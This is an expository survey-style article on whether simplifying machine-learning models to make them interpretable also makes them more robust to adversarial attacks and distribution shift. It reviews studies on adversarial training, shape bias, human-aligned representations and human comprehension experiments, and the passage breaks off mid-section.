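# Whether simplifying a model so that people can understand it also makes it more robust

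## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Machine-learning models, especially neural networks, have two well-known weaknesses. Small changes to an input can make them give wrong answers, and people usually cannot work out how they reach their answers. Researchers study the first problem as robustness and the second as interpretability. A robust model still gives correct answers when an attacker tampers with its inputs or when conditions differ from those in its training data.

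Some researchers think that simplifying a model would make it both easier to understand and more robust. An explanation of a network that a person can follow must leave out nearly all of its millions of internal numbers. On this view, removing the same detail from the model itself, or from the data it learns from, makes the model harder to fool and better at coping with changed conditions, because attackers exploit that detail and it fails to carry over to new settings.

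*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) states the idea most directly, calling robustness to attack a "byproduct of interpretability". Its argument starts from human vision. A person recognizes a handwritten number by the direction and position of its strokes. Tampering too faint to see doesn't change the strokes, so it doesn't fool the person, and it shouldn't fool a model that relies on strokes either. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because it shows only that one system with comprehensible features, human vision, is also robust. Human vision differs from a neural network in many other ways, any of which might explain its robustness.

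### Where the idea comes from

The claim has no single origin. It does not appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), where one might expect to find it. This is a long catalogue of research topics that Richard Mallah wrote for a conference on beneficial AI. Its nearest remark is that one can define coarse abstractions of neural networks that people can more easily verify against safety constraints. That remark is about making proofs easier, and finding an abstraction of a network does not make the network itself safer.

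The same catalogue also contains two remarks that weigh against the claim. Producing a fully informative report for a human overseer may make a system somewhat less accurate or reliable, and making a system transparent can create new security holes, since adversaries may learn to exploit what they can now see.

The claim is easier to trace in the technical literature. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) credits Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim with suggesting that models aligned with human-interpretable features may avoid relying on accidental patterns. It credits Ross and Doshi-Velez with showing that adding an interpretability constraint to the quantity a network minimises in training can make the network more resistant to attack.

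In 2019, most of the evidence concerned the reverse claim, that making a model more robust makes it easier to understand. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reported that more robust networks have clearer saliency maps, which are pictures of how strongly each part of an input affects the output. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019) found that robust training produces internal features that people can recognise when a computer draws them, whereas the features of ordinary networks are mostly unintelligible. *Does Interpretability of Neural Networks Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examined whether interpretability leads to robustness, and called the matter "obscure". A year later, *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) found no agreement in earlier work on how the two relate.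 *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) describes a continuing debate between people who think interpretable models are inherently more robust and people who think interpretability introduces new vulnerabilities.

### What someone might simplify

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "simplify", which covers at least five different operations.

- Someone can simplify the input or the dataset, for instance by blurring images or dropping columns from a table before training.
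- Someone can cut down the set of features a model uses, so that its output depends on ten measurements and ignores the other ninety.
- Someone can simplify the internal code, the pattern of activity by which a network represents its input, so that fewer features are active at once or fewer of them overlap.
- Someone can choose a simpler form of model, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules, in place of a network.
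- Someone can leave the model as it is and write a simple explanation of it afterwards.

The last of these needs separate treatment because much of what people call interpretability consists of it. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes such explanations as compressed representations. Applying a method of explanation $\psi$ to the function $h$ that the model has learned gives an explanation $R=\psi(h)$, which is smaller than $h$ in some respect, such as the number of features it mentions ($|R|<|h|$). Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour near a single prediction, and SHAP, which treats the features as players in a cooperative game and reports those that contributed most.

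That operation does not change $h$. The model still returns the same output for every input, altered or not, so its robustness does not change either. An explanation made afterwards can add robustness only if it replaces the model or guides a change to it. If it replaces the model, engineers must test the replacement in its own right. *Explainability-Guided Defense* instead uses explanations to guide changes to the model. It uses LIME to flag features that look accidental, then suppresses the model's use of them through further rounds of training.

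Better engineering will not remove the gap between a model and its explanation. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that a practical explanation need not be true, so long as it approximates the truth, is relevant to the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. That standard is reasonable for telling someone why a bank refused a loan, but poor for security, because an attacker looks for places where the approximation fails. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) lists the practical problems: the explanatory model and the working model diverge unless someone keeps them consistent, and readers may mistake an accessible account for the actual mechanism.

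An explanation can make a person and a model more robust together, even though the model is unchanged, if the person reads it and catches the model's error. But providing an explanation does not guarantee this. Wan and colleagues ran a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where a model predicted which newly registered people would still be out of work a year later. At three job centres, 79 counsellors saw the prediction with six features selected by SHAP, while 77 counsellors at three other centres saw only the prediction. Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation displayed a feature about which they already held a contrary belief. The researchers interpret this to mean that the display drew attention to the disputed feature and away from everything else that mattered.

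AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects that simple accounts capture general patterns but miss the edge cases, which are often where the risks lie. The objection is strong against explanations produced after a model is trained. It is weaker against a rule list that replaces the network, since such a model has no hidden exceptions, though it may well get unusual cases wrong.

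### What robustness means

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep the right output when an attacker changes the input within a stated limit. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Let the attacker add any change $\delta$ whose size is at most $\varepsilon$. The quantity of interest is the average, over the data, of the worst loss the attacker can cause:

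$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, this is the ordinary average loss. In the standard illustration, adding a pattern too faint to see makes a network confidently label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The limit on the attacker's changes matters because a model that withstands every brightness change of up to one per cent may still fail if the attacker can rotate the picture.

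Researchers generally can't compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by attacking the model. The usual attack follows the gradient, the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back inside the permitted radius if it falls outside, and repeats. The loss the attack reaches is a lower bound on the worst case, so a failed attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor.

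Adversarial training puts the same procedure to use as a defence: the model learns from inputs altered to raise its error. A recent instance comes from Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, who trained a small language model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Here the first term is the loss on ordinary text. The second is the loss after a ten-step attack on the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. Elimadi tried 0.2 and 0.5.

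A failed attack is only weak evidence that a defence works, so two more terms are needed to judge a reported defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. If a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest of eight shades, for example, an adaptive attacker plans changes just large enough to push pixels over the rounding thresholds. Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the direction of attack without removing the weakness. Rounding does this by making the model's output flat almost everywhere, which leaves no slope for an attack to follow, but inputs that fool the model remain as close to the original inputs as before.

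Elimadi checked for this by requiring the loss after one attack step and the loss after ten steps to be within 0.10 nats of each other (a nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms). A model that withstands one step but fails under ten is robust only to weak attacks. Four of six adversarially trained candidates passed. The check is useful but not conclusive, because if a model's gradients gave no direction at all, both attacks would fail equally and the gap would be close to zero, so the model would pass.

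Robustness to distribution shift means keeping accuracy when inputs differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, not because of an attacker. For example, a speech recogniser trained on recordings from quiet rooms might be used in a car. A model can be robust to distribution shift without being robust to attacks, or the reverse. The reason involves two kinds of feature that are easy to confuse.

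A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean data, but a small change to the input can reverse its prediction. An example would be a faint texture that happens to accompany cats in photographs. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) retells a story about a father who teaches his son what a sports car is by pointing at examples on a motorway. When an old red Beetle passes, the boy shouts "sports car", because all the sports cars had been red. Redness is spurious here, but it is robust in the adversarial sense, because a change too small to see can't turn a red car blue. The cat texture might predict cats in photographs from every camera and still be non-robust. A simplification that removes one kind of feature may therefore leave the other in place.

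### How to find out whether people comprehend a model

A model or an explanation is comprehensible if people can use it to predict, check or correct the model's behaviour. Only a test with people can establish this. Much of the literature relies on substitutes, such as the number of rules or how a saliency map looks, and some relies only on the researchers' impression that the result makes sense.

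The most careful early experiments on the substitutes are reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), by a group at Harvard and Google. The researchers recruited 600 people online and showed them short sets of if-then rules, supposedly the reasoning of a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. The alien setting was meant to stop participants from drawing on what they already knew. Each question gave some observations, the rules and a recommendation, and participants had to say whether the recommendation followed. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts (such as "windy", defined as checking the news or coughing), and how often the same condition recurred.

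Every kind of added complexity slowed people down, though not equally. An extra line added 3 to 4 seconds, a new concept added about 8 seconds in the meal version and 5 in the medical one, and a repeated condition added only about 2. Participants were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it occurred than when they named it once, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

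Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the work with 900 participants and two more tasks. Besides verifying a recommendation, participants had to produce one from the rules (simulation) or say whether a recommendation would still be right after one observation changed (a counterfactual question). Each new concept now added about 6 seconds to response times in both versions, and going from one concept to five added roughly 20 seconds. Longer rules added roughly 10 seconds. Repetition added a few seconds at most, and its effect was not statistically significant. The pattern held across all three tasks, and counterfactual questions generally took the longest to answer.

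These results deserve some caution because the researchers wrote the rules by hand and dropped people who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 in the second study. Accuracy hardly changed in either study, so the evidence of burden comes from answer times and from participants' ratings of how easy the rules were to use, which generally worsened as the rules grew more complex. Participants also had to work through every new concept to reach the answer, so part of the extra time was extra work. Still, the finding matters for any method that makes a model "simpler" by giving it a new vocabulary, because a rewritten model with few active parts may require readers to learn dozens of new concepts.

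In two experiments reported in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught 99 people to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti from rule-based explanations. Some explanations had irrelevant details removed or grouped together ("water or mud" for two habitats with the same consequence). Grouping details raised accuracy on new cases, but removing them did not. Removal does seem to have saved time, since participants whose explanations had both treatments answered faster than those given full explanations and those given grouping alone. The groups were small, and the overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance ($p=0.049$). If the result holds, removing details and grouping them help readers in different ways, and only removal resembles what people usually mean by simplifying a model.

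The larger experiment gives stronger evidence against the assumption that simple models are comprehensible. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People predicted well when the algorithm followed a concept that they could readily call to mind, hold as a single idea, and apply in the same way as the algorithm did. When any one of these conditions failed, accuracy fell to near chance. Some algorithms built on large language models met all three conditions, while some that only counted words did not. So an engineer can greatly simplify a model without making it any easier to understand.

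Studying a readable model can make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) measured comprehension by how well people handled new cases after studying rules that a machine had learned. In some conditions, they did worse than before they studied the rules. The proposed reason is that the rules were complex and hard to apply mentally.

### How the two properties might be related

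If simplified models are more robust in some collection of results, the pattern could have several causes, and these have different consequences for anyone building a system.

1. Simplicity causes robustness. Then simplifying a model is itself a defence.
2. Robustness causes simplicity. Then engineers should train for robustness and collect the comprehensibility as a bonus, and simplifying a model by other means may protect nothing.
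3. A third factor causes both.
4. The two conflict, so that gaining one costs some of the other.
5. No general relation holds, and the answer changes with the kind of simplification, the kind of robustness and the task.

The third possibility is less exotic than it sounds. For small changes, the worst loss an attacker can cause is roughly

$$L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the input and, for this purpose, size means ordinary straight-line distance. Many saliency maps are drawings of a gradient of the same kind. Anything that makes a network's gradients smaller and smoother will therefore tend to lower the first-order damage from attacks and tidy up the picture, whether or not anyone understands the model better. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, suggests that the link between adversarial examples and gradient-based explanations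 may come from exactly this shared dependence.

Comparing finished models cannot separate these possibilities, because models that differ in simplicity usually also differ in size, data and accuracy. Differences in accuracy are the most misleading. A classifier that labels every input "cat" is as simple as a model can be, and anyone can predict its output and no attack can change it, but it is useless. Any comparison has to hold accuracy on clean data roughly fixed, or at least report how much accuracy was lost through simplification.

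To test whether simplicity causes robustness, an experimenter has to change only the model's simplicity, train it without attacks, and then test it with adaptive attacks. To test the reverse, the experimenter trains for robustness alone and measures how comprehensibility changes. A third factor would be the likely explanation if the link disappears when that factor is held fixed, or if some intervention changes one property without the other. If the two properties conflict, improving one should worsen the other even when accuracy is held equal. If they have no general relation, the link should be positive in some settings and negative in others.

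Elimadi's study is a good example of the second kind of test. Two copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same billion tokens of text in the same order. One copy was trained normally and the other adversarially, which cut the extra loss that an attack could cause from 1.64 nats to 0.36. Both still completed more than 99 per cent of test sentences with the right name, in a task that requires working out which of two people receives something. Elimadi then counted the connections in the circuit behind that skill, meaning the part of the network that is enough to reproduce the behaviour to a stated degree of faithfulness.

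| Faithfulness required | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's circuit was much smaller when Elimadi required it to reproduce 90 or 95 per cent of the behaviour, but no smaller when a rougher match was enough. Below 85 per cent, neither subgraph reproduces the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit by Elimadi's own standard. The difference at 90 and 95 per cent recurred in every robust model that passed the checks, and with a second body of training text. This is decent evidence that robust training can cause one kind of simplicity in one small model. It would take an experiment with people to find out whether the smaller circuit is any easier for them to predict, check or correct.

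## The view that simplification makes models more robust

Elimadi trained a model for robustness and found a smaller circuit afterwards. Some researchers expect the reverse to work too, so that removing detail from a model would make it harder to fool. Their arguments draw on how weak features add up, comparisons with human vision, and the practical work of finding a model's mistakes.

### Weak features give an attacker more to push

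Suppose a model must guess a label $y$ that is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of a hundred weak features is a random number with mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches the label only 62% of the time. This setup comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), with specific numbers filled in for this example.

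Averaging the hundred weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean $0.3y$ and a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, so it has the wrong sign only when it strays more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, and accuracy is about 99.9%. An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.6 can push all the weak ones against the label, which moves their average to $-0.3y$ and reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, because it only turns 1 into 0.4. A rule that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

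More generally, the average of $k$ weak features under a shift of $\varepsilon$ has accuracy $\Phi\big((0.3-\varepsilon)\sqrt{k}\big)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Rule | No attack | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 62% | 54% | 38% |
| Average of 25 weak features | 93% | 69% | 7% |
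| Average of 100 weak features | 99.9% | 84% | 0.1% |

A weak feature hurts when an attacker can move it further than its typical lean towards the correct label, which here is 0.3, and helps otherwise. This matters more than how many features the model uses. Each added feature makes the average worse under the larger shift but better under the smaller one, so the common claim that every weak feature gives an attacker one more thing to push is right only for the larger shift.

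Dropping the weak features raises the error rate on untouched data from about one case in 740 to one in 20. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid a trade-off between accuracy on untouched data and accuracy under attack if the attacker can shift features by at least twice their lean. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so a rule with 99% accuracy must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where they contradict the strong one. The attack makes the other 95% of cases look exactly like these contradictions, but now the weak features are wrong. The rule therefore gets at most a fifth of those cases right, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

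The gain also depends on keeping the right feature. A rule that kept a single weak feature would be just as short as one that kept the strong feature, but far worse. Even the strong feature might be a bad choice under distribution shift, because it could be spurious, like the redness of the sports cars. The rule that averages a hundred numbers is also easy to understand, since anyone who knows it can predict its output with a pocket calculator, but it is the most fragile in the table.

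Tsipras and colleagues tried the idea on real data, with a classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens by adding up weighted pixels. For such a classifier, one can calculate the worst attack exactly. If the attacker may change every pixel by $\varepsilon$, the score in favour of the correct label falls from $y\,w^\top x$ to

$$y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on pixel $i$. Each pixel with a non-zero weight adds to the attacker's total, so it is roughly worth using only if its correlation with the label exceeds $\varepsilon$. Ordinary training ignores this threshold. It produced a classifier that got 92% of test images right, but only 15% when each pixel could change by a fifth of its range. Adversarial training raised the second figure to about 75%. The researchers then trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the few pixels that correlated best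 with the label, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added weaker pixels, accuracy rose on clean images and fell under attack.

This is good evidence that simplification can cause robustness. Only the set of features changed, training used no attacks, and the result rests on an exact calculation, so gradient masking can't explain it. But this was about as easy as such a test gets. Photographs are harder because no single pixel in a picture of a dog predicts the label, so researchers must first find out which patterns are robust. Two attempts at this are datasets stripped of non-robust features and the information bottleneck, a training method that limits how much information about the input a network's internal representation keeps.

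### Human vision as a guide to what to ignore

People might already know what to leave out, so a network that represents the world as they do could ignore whatever they ignore, as with the handwritten numbers. There is some evidence that people use less detail than networks. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes measurements by Subramanian and colleagues on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. People recognised objects from a band of detail one octave wide, meaning that the finest detail in the band was twice as fine as the coarsest. Networks used much wider bands, which made them sensitive to noise that doesn't affect people's recognition.

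Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image-recognition networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They measured each network's alignment, meaning how closely the similarities between its internal representations of images followed the similarities people judged. They then compared the networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that most networks misclassify. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned networks got 60% right, the five least aligned got 31%, and the five nearest the average got 10%. Two other measures of alignment gave the same order, as did tests on sketches and on artistic renditions of the same objects.

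The dip in the middle was expected. Sucholutsky and Griffiths model learning as a conversation in which a teacher answers questions such as "is this more like A or more like B?" If teacher and pupil disagree on a fraction $e$ of such questions, each answer carries

$$C=1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits of information. With 10% disagreement, that comes to 0.53 bits. With 50%, it is zero. With 90%, it is 0.53 again, because a pupil who knows that the answers are usually reversed can reverse them back. The theory fits learning from a few examples better than it fits robustness, and the networks nearest the average alignment need not be those that disagree with people half the time. But the pattern matters for anyone hoping to use human likeness as a defence. Making a poorly aligned network somewhat more human-like could move it into the dip. The researchers themselves call alignment "often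 a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for the benefits they measured.

Even "sufficient" overstates the evidence, because the five most aligned networks may have been better in general, with more training data or better training methods. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths controlled for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlations they tabulated between a network's squared distance from average alignment and its performance on the three harder sets ranged from 0.11 to 0.24. Squaring the distance treats a network far below average alignment the same as one equally far above it.

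An experiment that changes alignment is more informative than a comparison of finished networks. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment. The researchers adjusted a large vision model's representations to match people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. The adjusted model then served as a teacher, producing similar judgements for a great many ImageNet pictures, and the researchers fine-tuned several existing networks to reproduce them.

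The fine-tuned networks agreed with people far more often about broad categories. Before fine-tuning, a standard network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed them with other animals. When the networks saw only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. All the networks also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

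These are solid gains in robustness to distribution shift, and they are much stronger evidence of a causal effect than the earlier study provided, because the researchers intervened. But some of the gains may have come from the large teacher's own knowledge rather than from people's judgements. It is also doubtful whether the operation counts as simplification, since the networks did not become smaller or use fewer features. They learned to group things as people do, which is more like the grouping of details that helped readers in Saribatur, Langer and Schmid's experiments than like the removal of details. People may find such a network easier to predict, but its agreement with human judgements is not itself a test of that.

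Both studies also call ImageNet-A "adversarial", although nobody altered its photographs to defeat a particular network. The evidence is weaker for deliberate attacks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested 118 vision models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and compared their robustness with their scores on 106 benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks measure similarity to human behaviour or to recordings from primate brains. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only for the weakest attack. Under stronger attacks, higher scores on many of the behavioural benchmarks were associated with lower robustness.

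Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven models whose first layers simulate the primary visual cortex, because these models altered or masked the gradients and AutoAttack would not run on them. Earlier work had reported that this design made networks more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that weak tests made the gains look larger than they were. That removes some of the most direct support for copying human vision as a defence against attacks.

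A network can evidently gain a good deal of robustness to small attacks without classifying images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures that two of them would confidently place in different classes. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator, so the results looked something like natural photographs. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures. On pictures designed to make a given classifier disagree with another, that classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time, which is roughly chance. The majority opinion of other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The search looked for the classifiers' worst cases, so a fairer figure comes from 17 other robust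 models that weren't used in it. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### Whether shape is what makes the difference

Hoak and colleagues did find some benchmarks that predicted robustness well. Several of these measured whether a network recognises objects by shape rather than by texture, the repeating pattern of a surface. Shape is an attractive candidate for a simplified representation because an outline has much less detail than a photograph, people recognise objects from it easily, and noise or snow disturbs it less than it disturbs a fine pattern of fur.

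In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two objects, they went by shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, did so 22% of the time. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label but shape mostly still did. Training on the repainted pictures raised the network's preference for shape to 81%. Training on both the original and repainted pictures lowered its error score on a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, from 76.7 to 69.3. The researchers attributed this improvement to the network's use of shape. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 76.1% to 74.6%.

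The robustness may have another cause, because repainting both makes texture useless as a clue and exposes the network to an enormous variety of surfaces. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained a smaller network on 20 ImageNet classes, using several kinds of altered picture, including edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines with no texture. After a first stage on altered pictures, they added ordinary photographs to the training. Every version reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

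| Training pictures | Conflict pictures classified by shape (of 100) | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Edge maps are the purest simplification in the table. The network trained with them relied on shape about four times as often as the one trained on ordinary photographs, but it was slightly less robust. The most robust network relied on shape less than any other except the ordinary one. Across the six networks, reliance on shape and robustness are almost uncorrelated, but every network trained with repainted pictures was more robust than the two trained without them. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety in the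 training pictures produces the robustness, and that the preference for shape is a by-product.

That is a third factor that comparisons of finished models can't detect, and it undermines the original interpretation of Geirhos and colleagues' result. The tests show that an engineer can push a network towards a simpler, more human cue without making it more robust. They don't rule out that shape sometimes helps, because they covered only six networks and natural kinds of damage, with no attacker.

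Later work has mostly complicated this view. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with a stronger preference for shape usually coped better with changes of style and worse with noise. It advises against trying to make networks robust by increasing their preference for shape. By contrast, *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that teaching a network about silhouettes early in training raised its preference for shape and its accuracy across 17 unfamiliar sets of pictures. That result is encouraging but has the same weakness as the original one, because teaching with silhouettes may change more about a network than its preference for shape.

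Part of the premise, that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture, may also be wrong. When shape and texture conflict in a picture, the cue a network follows may not show how much it depends on either in normal pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much performance suffered. Convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. If these cues carry real information in those fields, a designer who removed them because people prefer shape would discard evidence the model needs. A general fact about human vision doesn't settle which features a model should keep.

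### Finding a bad feature by reading the model

The remaining argument is that simplicity makes a model more robust indirectly, because people can find and remove a spurious feature only in a model they can read. In the earlier sports car example, if all the sports cars in the training data are red, those in the test data probably are too, since engineers usually draw both sets from the same collection. A classifier that relies on redness would then score very well despite its mistake, but a person who could see that it relied on "red" would spot the problem at once.

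*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks, makes a version of this case. It argues that test sets can miss undesirable solutions and often reward them. Interpretability lets people look for flaws without deciding beforehand which ones to look for, and once they understand a flaw, they can redesign or retrain the network.

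"Only" is too strong, because a tester with photographs of red family cars would expose the same mistake without opening the model. But the tester would first have to think of colour, which a readable model could suggest. The argument is therefore strongest where nobody has a list of likely mistakes. Its conclusion is also weaker than those of the other two arguments, because a readable model with a spurious feature is just as fragile as an unreadable one until somebody notices the feature, judges it correctly and removes it. People can misjudge features, as the employment counsellors did in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Measuring how well removal works requires experiments on edited models.

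Räuker and colleagues write that interpretability research had so far produced few tools that were useful in practice, and that researchers too often mistook a plausible interpretation for an established one. They still describe interpretability as "closely linked" with adversarial robustness, and they list connections in both directions. More interpretable networks resist attacks better, and more robust networks are easier to interpret. People can use an understanding of a network to design attacks on it, and a successful attack reveals something about how the network works. They also give cases where the same component is both hard to interpret and vulnerable to attack, such as neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which attackers have exploited.

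Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, goes further and regards the study of interpretability and the study of attacks as inseparable. They would be one problem if the features that people can't interpret were usually the same ones that attackers can reverse, because removing those features would then improve both interpretability and robustness. However, Casper considers the correlation between the two properties inconclusive, because regularisation, which restrains what a network may learn, could produce both. Many of the studies that the survey cites used one form of regularisation, a penalty on large gradients with respect to the input, which can improve both properties without removing any of the features that people can't understand.

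## The view that robustness comes first and comprehensibility follows

Much of the evidence that robustness and comprehensibility are correlated comes from experiments in which researchers trained networks to resist attacks and then found that the networks looked simpler or more familiar to people. On a cautious reading, these experiments show that robustness makes a network somewhat easier to understand, but they don't show whether a comprehensible model is robust.

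This caution is justified, because a classifier that averages a hundred weak features is easy to predict but very easy to fool. A saliency map can also be clear only because of how it was drawn. SmoothGrad, for instance, cleans up a map by averaging the maps for many noisy copies of a picture, without changing the network. But in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) challenge the view that the effect runs only from robustness to comprehensibility. They trained networks to have human-looking gradients and found that the networks became more robust.

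### What researchers saw in robust networks

This line of work began with the observation of a side effect of adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel affected the loss in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. These gradients followed edges and other features that matter to people in the robust networks, but looked much more like random noise in the ordinary ones. According to the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), the altered pictures that fool a robust network also tend to show visible features of the wrong class, whereas those that fool an ordinary network contain what looks like meaningless noise.

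Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at what the networks store about a picture. They trained ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 and took the list of numbers $R(x)$ in the layer just before the output. Then they started from one picture $x_1$, of a dog, say, and adjusted its pixels to bring its list as close as possible to that of an unrelated picture $x_2$, say of a bird:

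$$\min_{\delta}\ \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|$$

With the ordinary network, the researchers could match the bird's list almost exactly while the picture still looked like the dog, but with the robust network, the picture came to resemble the bird. The same happened with objects outside the training classes. When the researchers limited how much the pixels could change, they could not closely match the robust network's list until they allowed changes much larger than those in the attacks used to train it.

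Engstrom and colleagues also drew single features by changing a picture's pixels to raise one number in the list a network uses to represent it. Only the robust network's drawings were readily recognisable, and adding rules to smooth the ordinary network's drawings helped little. Their explanation is that people ignore small changes to pixels, so a network trained not to respond to them will tend to use features more like ours.

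The distance measurements are solid evidence that robust training changes the whole representation, not just the network's behaviour near its training images. It is less obvious that the representation became simpler. The main content of a picture can be recovered from the robust network's list, but this suggests that the list preserves what people would notice, not that it holds less. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) gives more direct evidence of simplicity. It found that robust networks relied more on shape than texture and contained simpler, more generic features than ordinary networks. Elimadi's smaller circuits are similar evidence for a language model.

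### Gradients that follow real images

Several competing explanations account for different parts of what researchers saw. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, start from the fact that real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Of all the small changes that could be made to a photograph of a dog, a few give another plausible photograph, perhaps with a longer ear, but nearly all just add speckle. Researchers call the set of plausible pictures the image manifold.

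A small example shows why an ordinary classifier's gradient might point away from the data. Suppose each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $x_1$ is $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other, and $x_2$ is always within 0.01 of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1$ labels every input correctly. So does one that uses the sign of $x_1+10x_2$, because $10x_2$ never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. But the point $(1,0)$ is at distance 1 from the first classifier's decision boundary and only $1/\sqrt{101}\approx 0.1$ from the second's. The shortest path to the second boundary runs almost parallel to the $x_2$ axis, into a region with no data.

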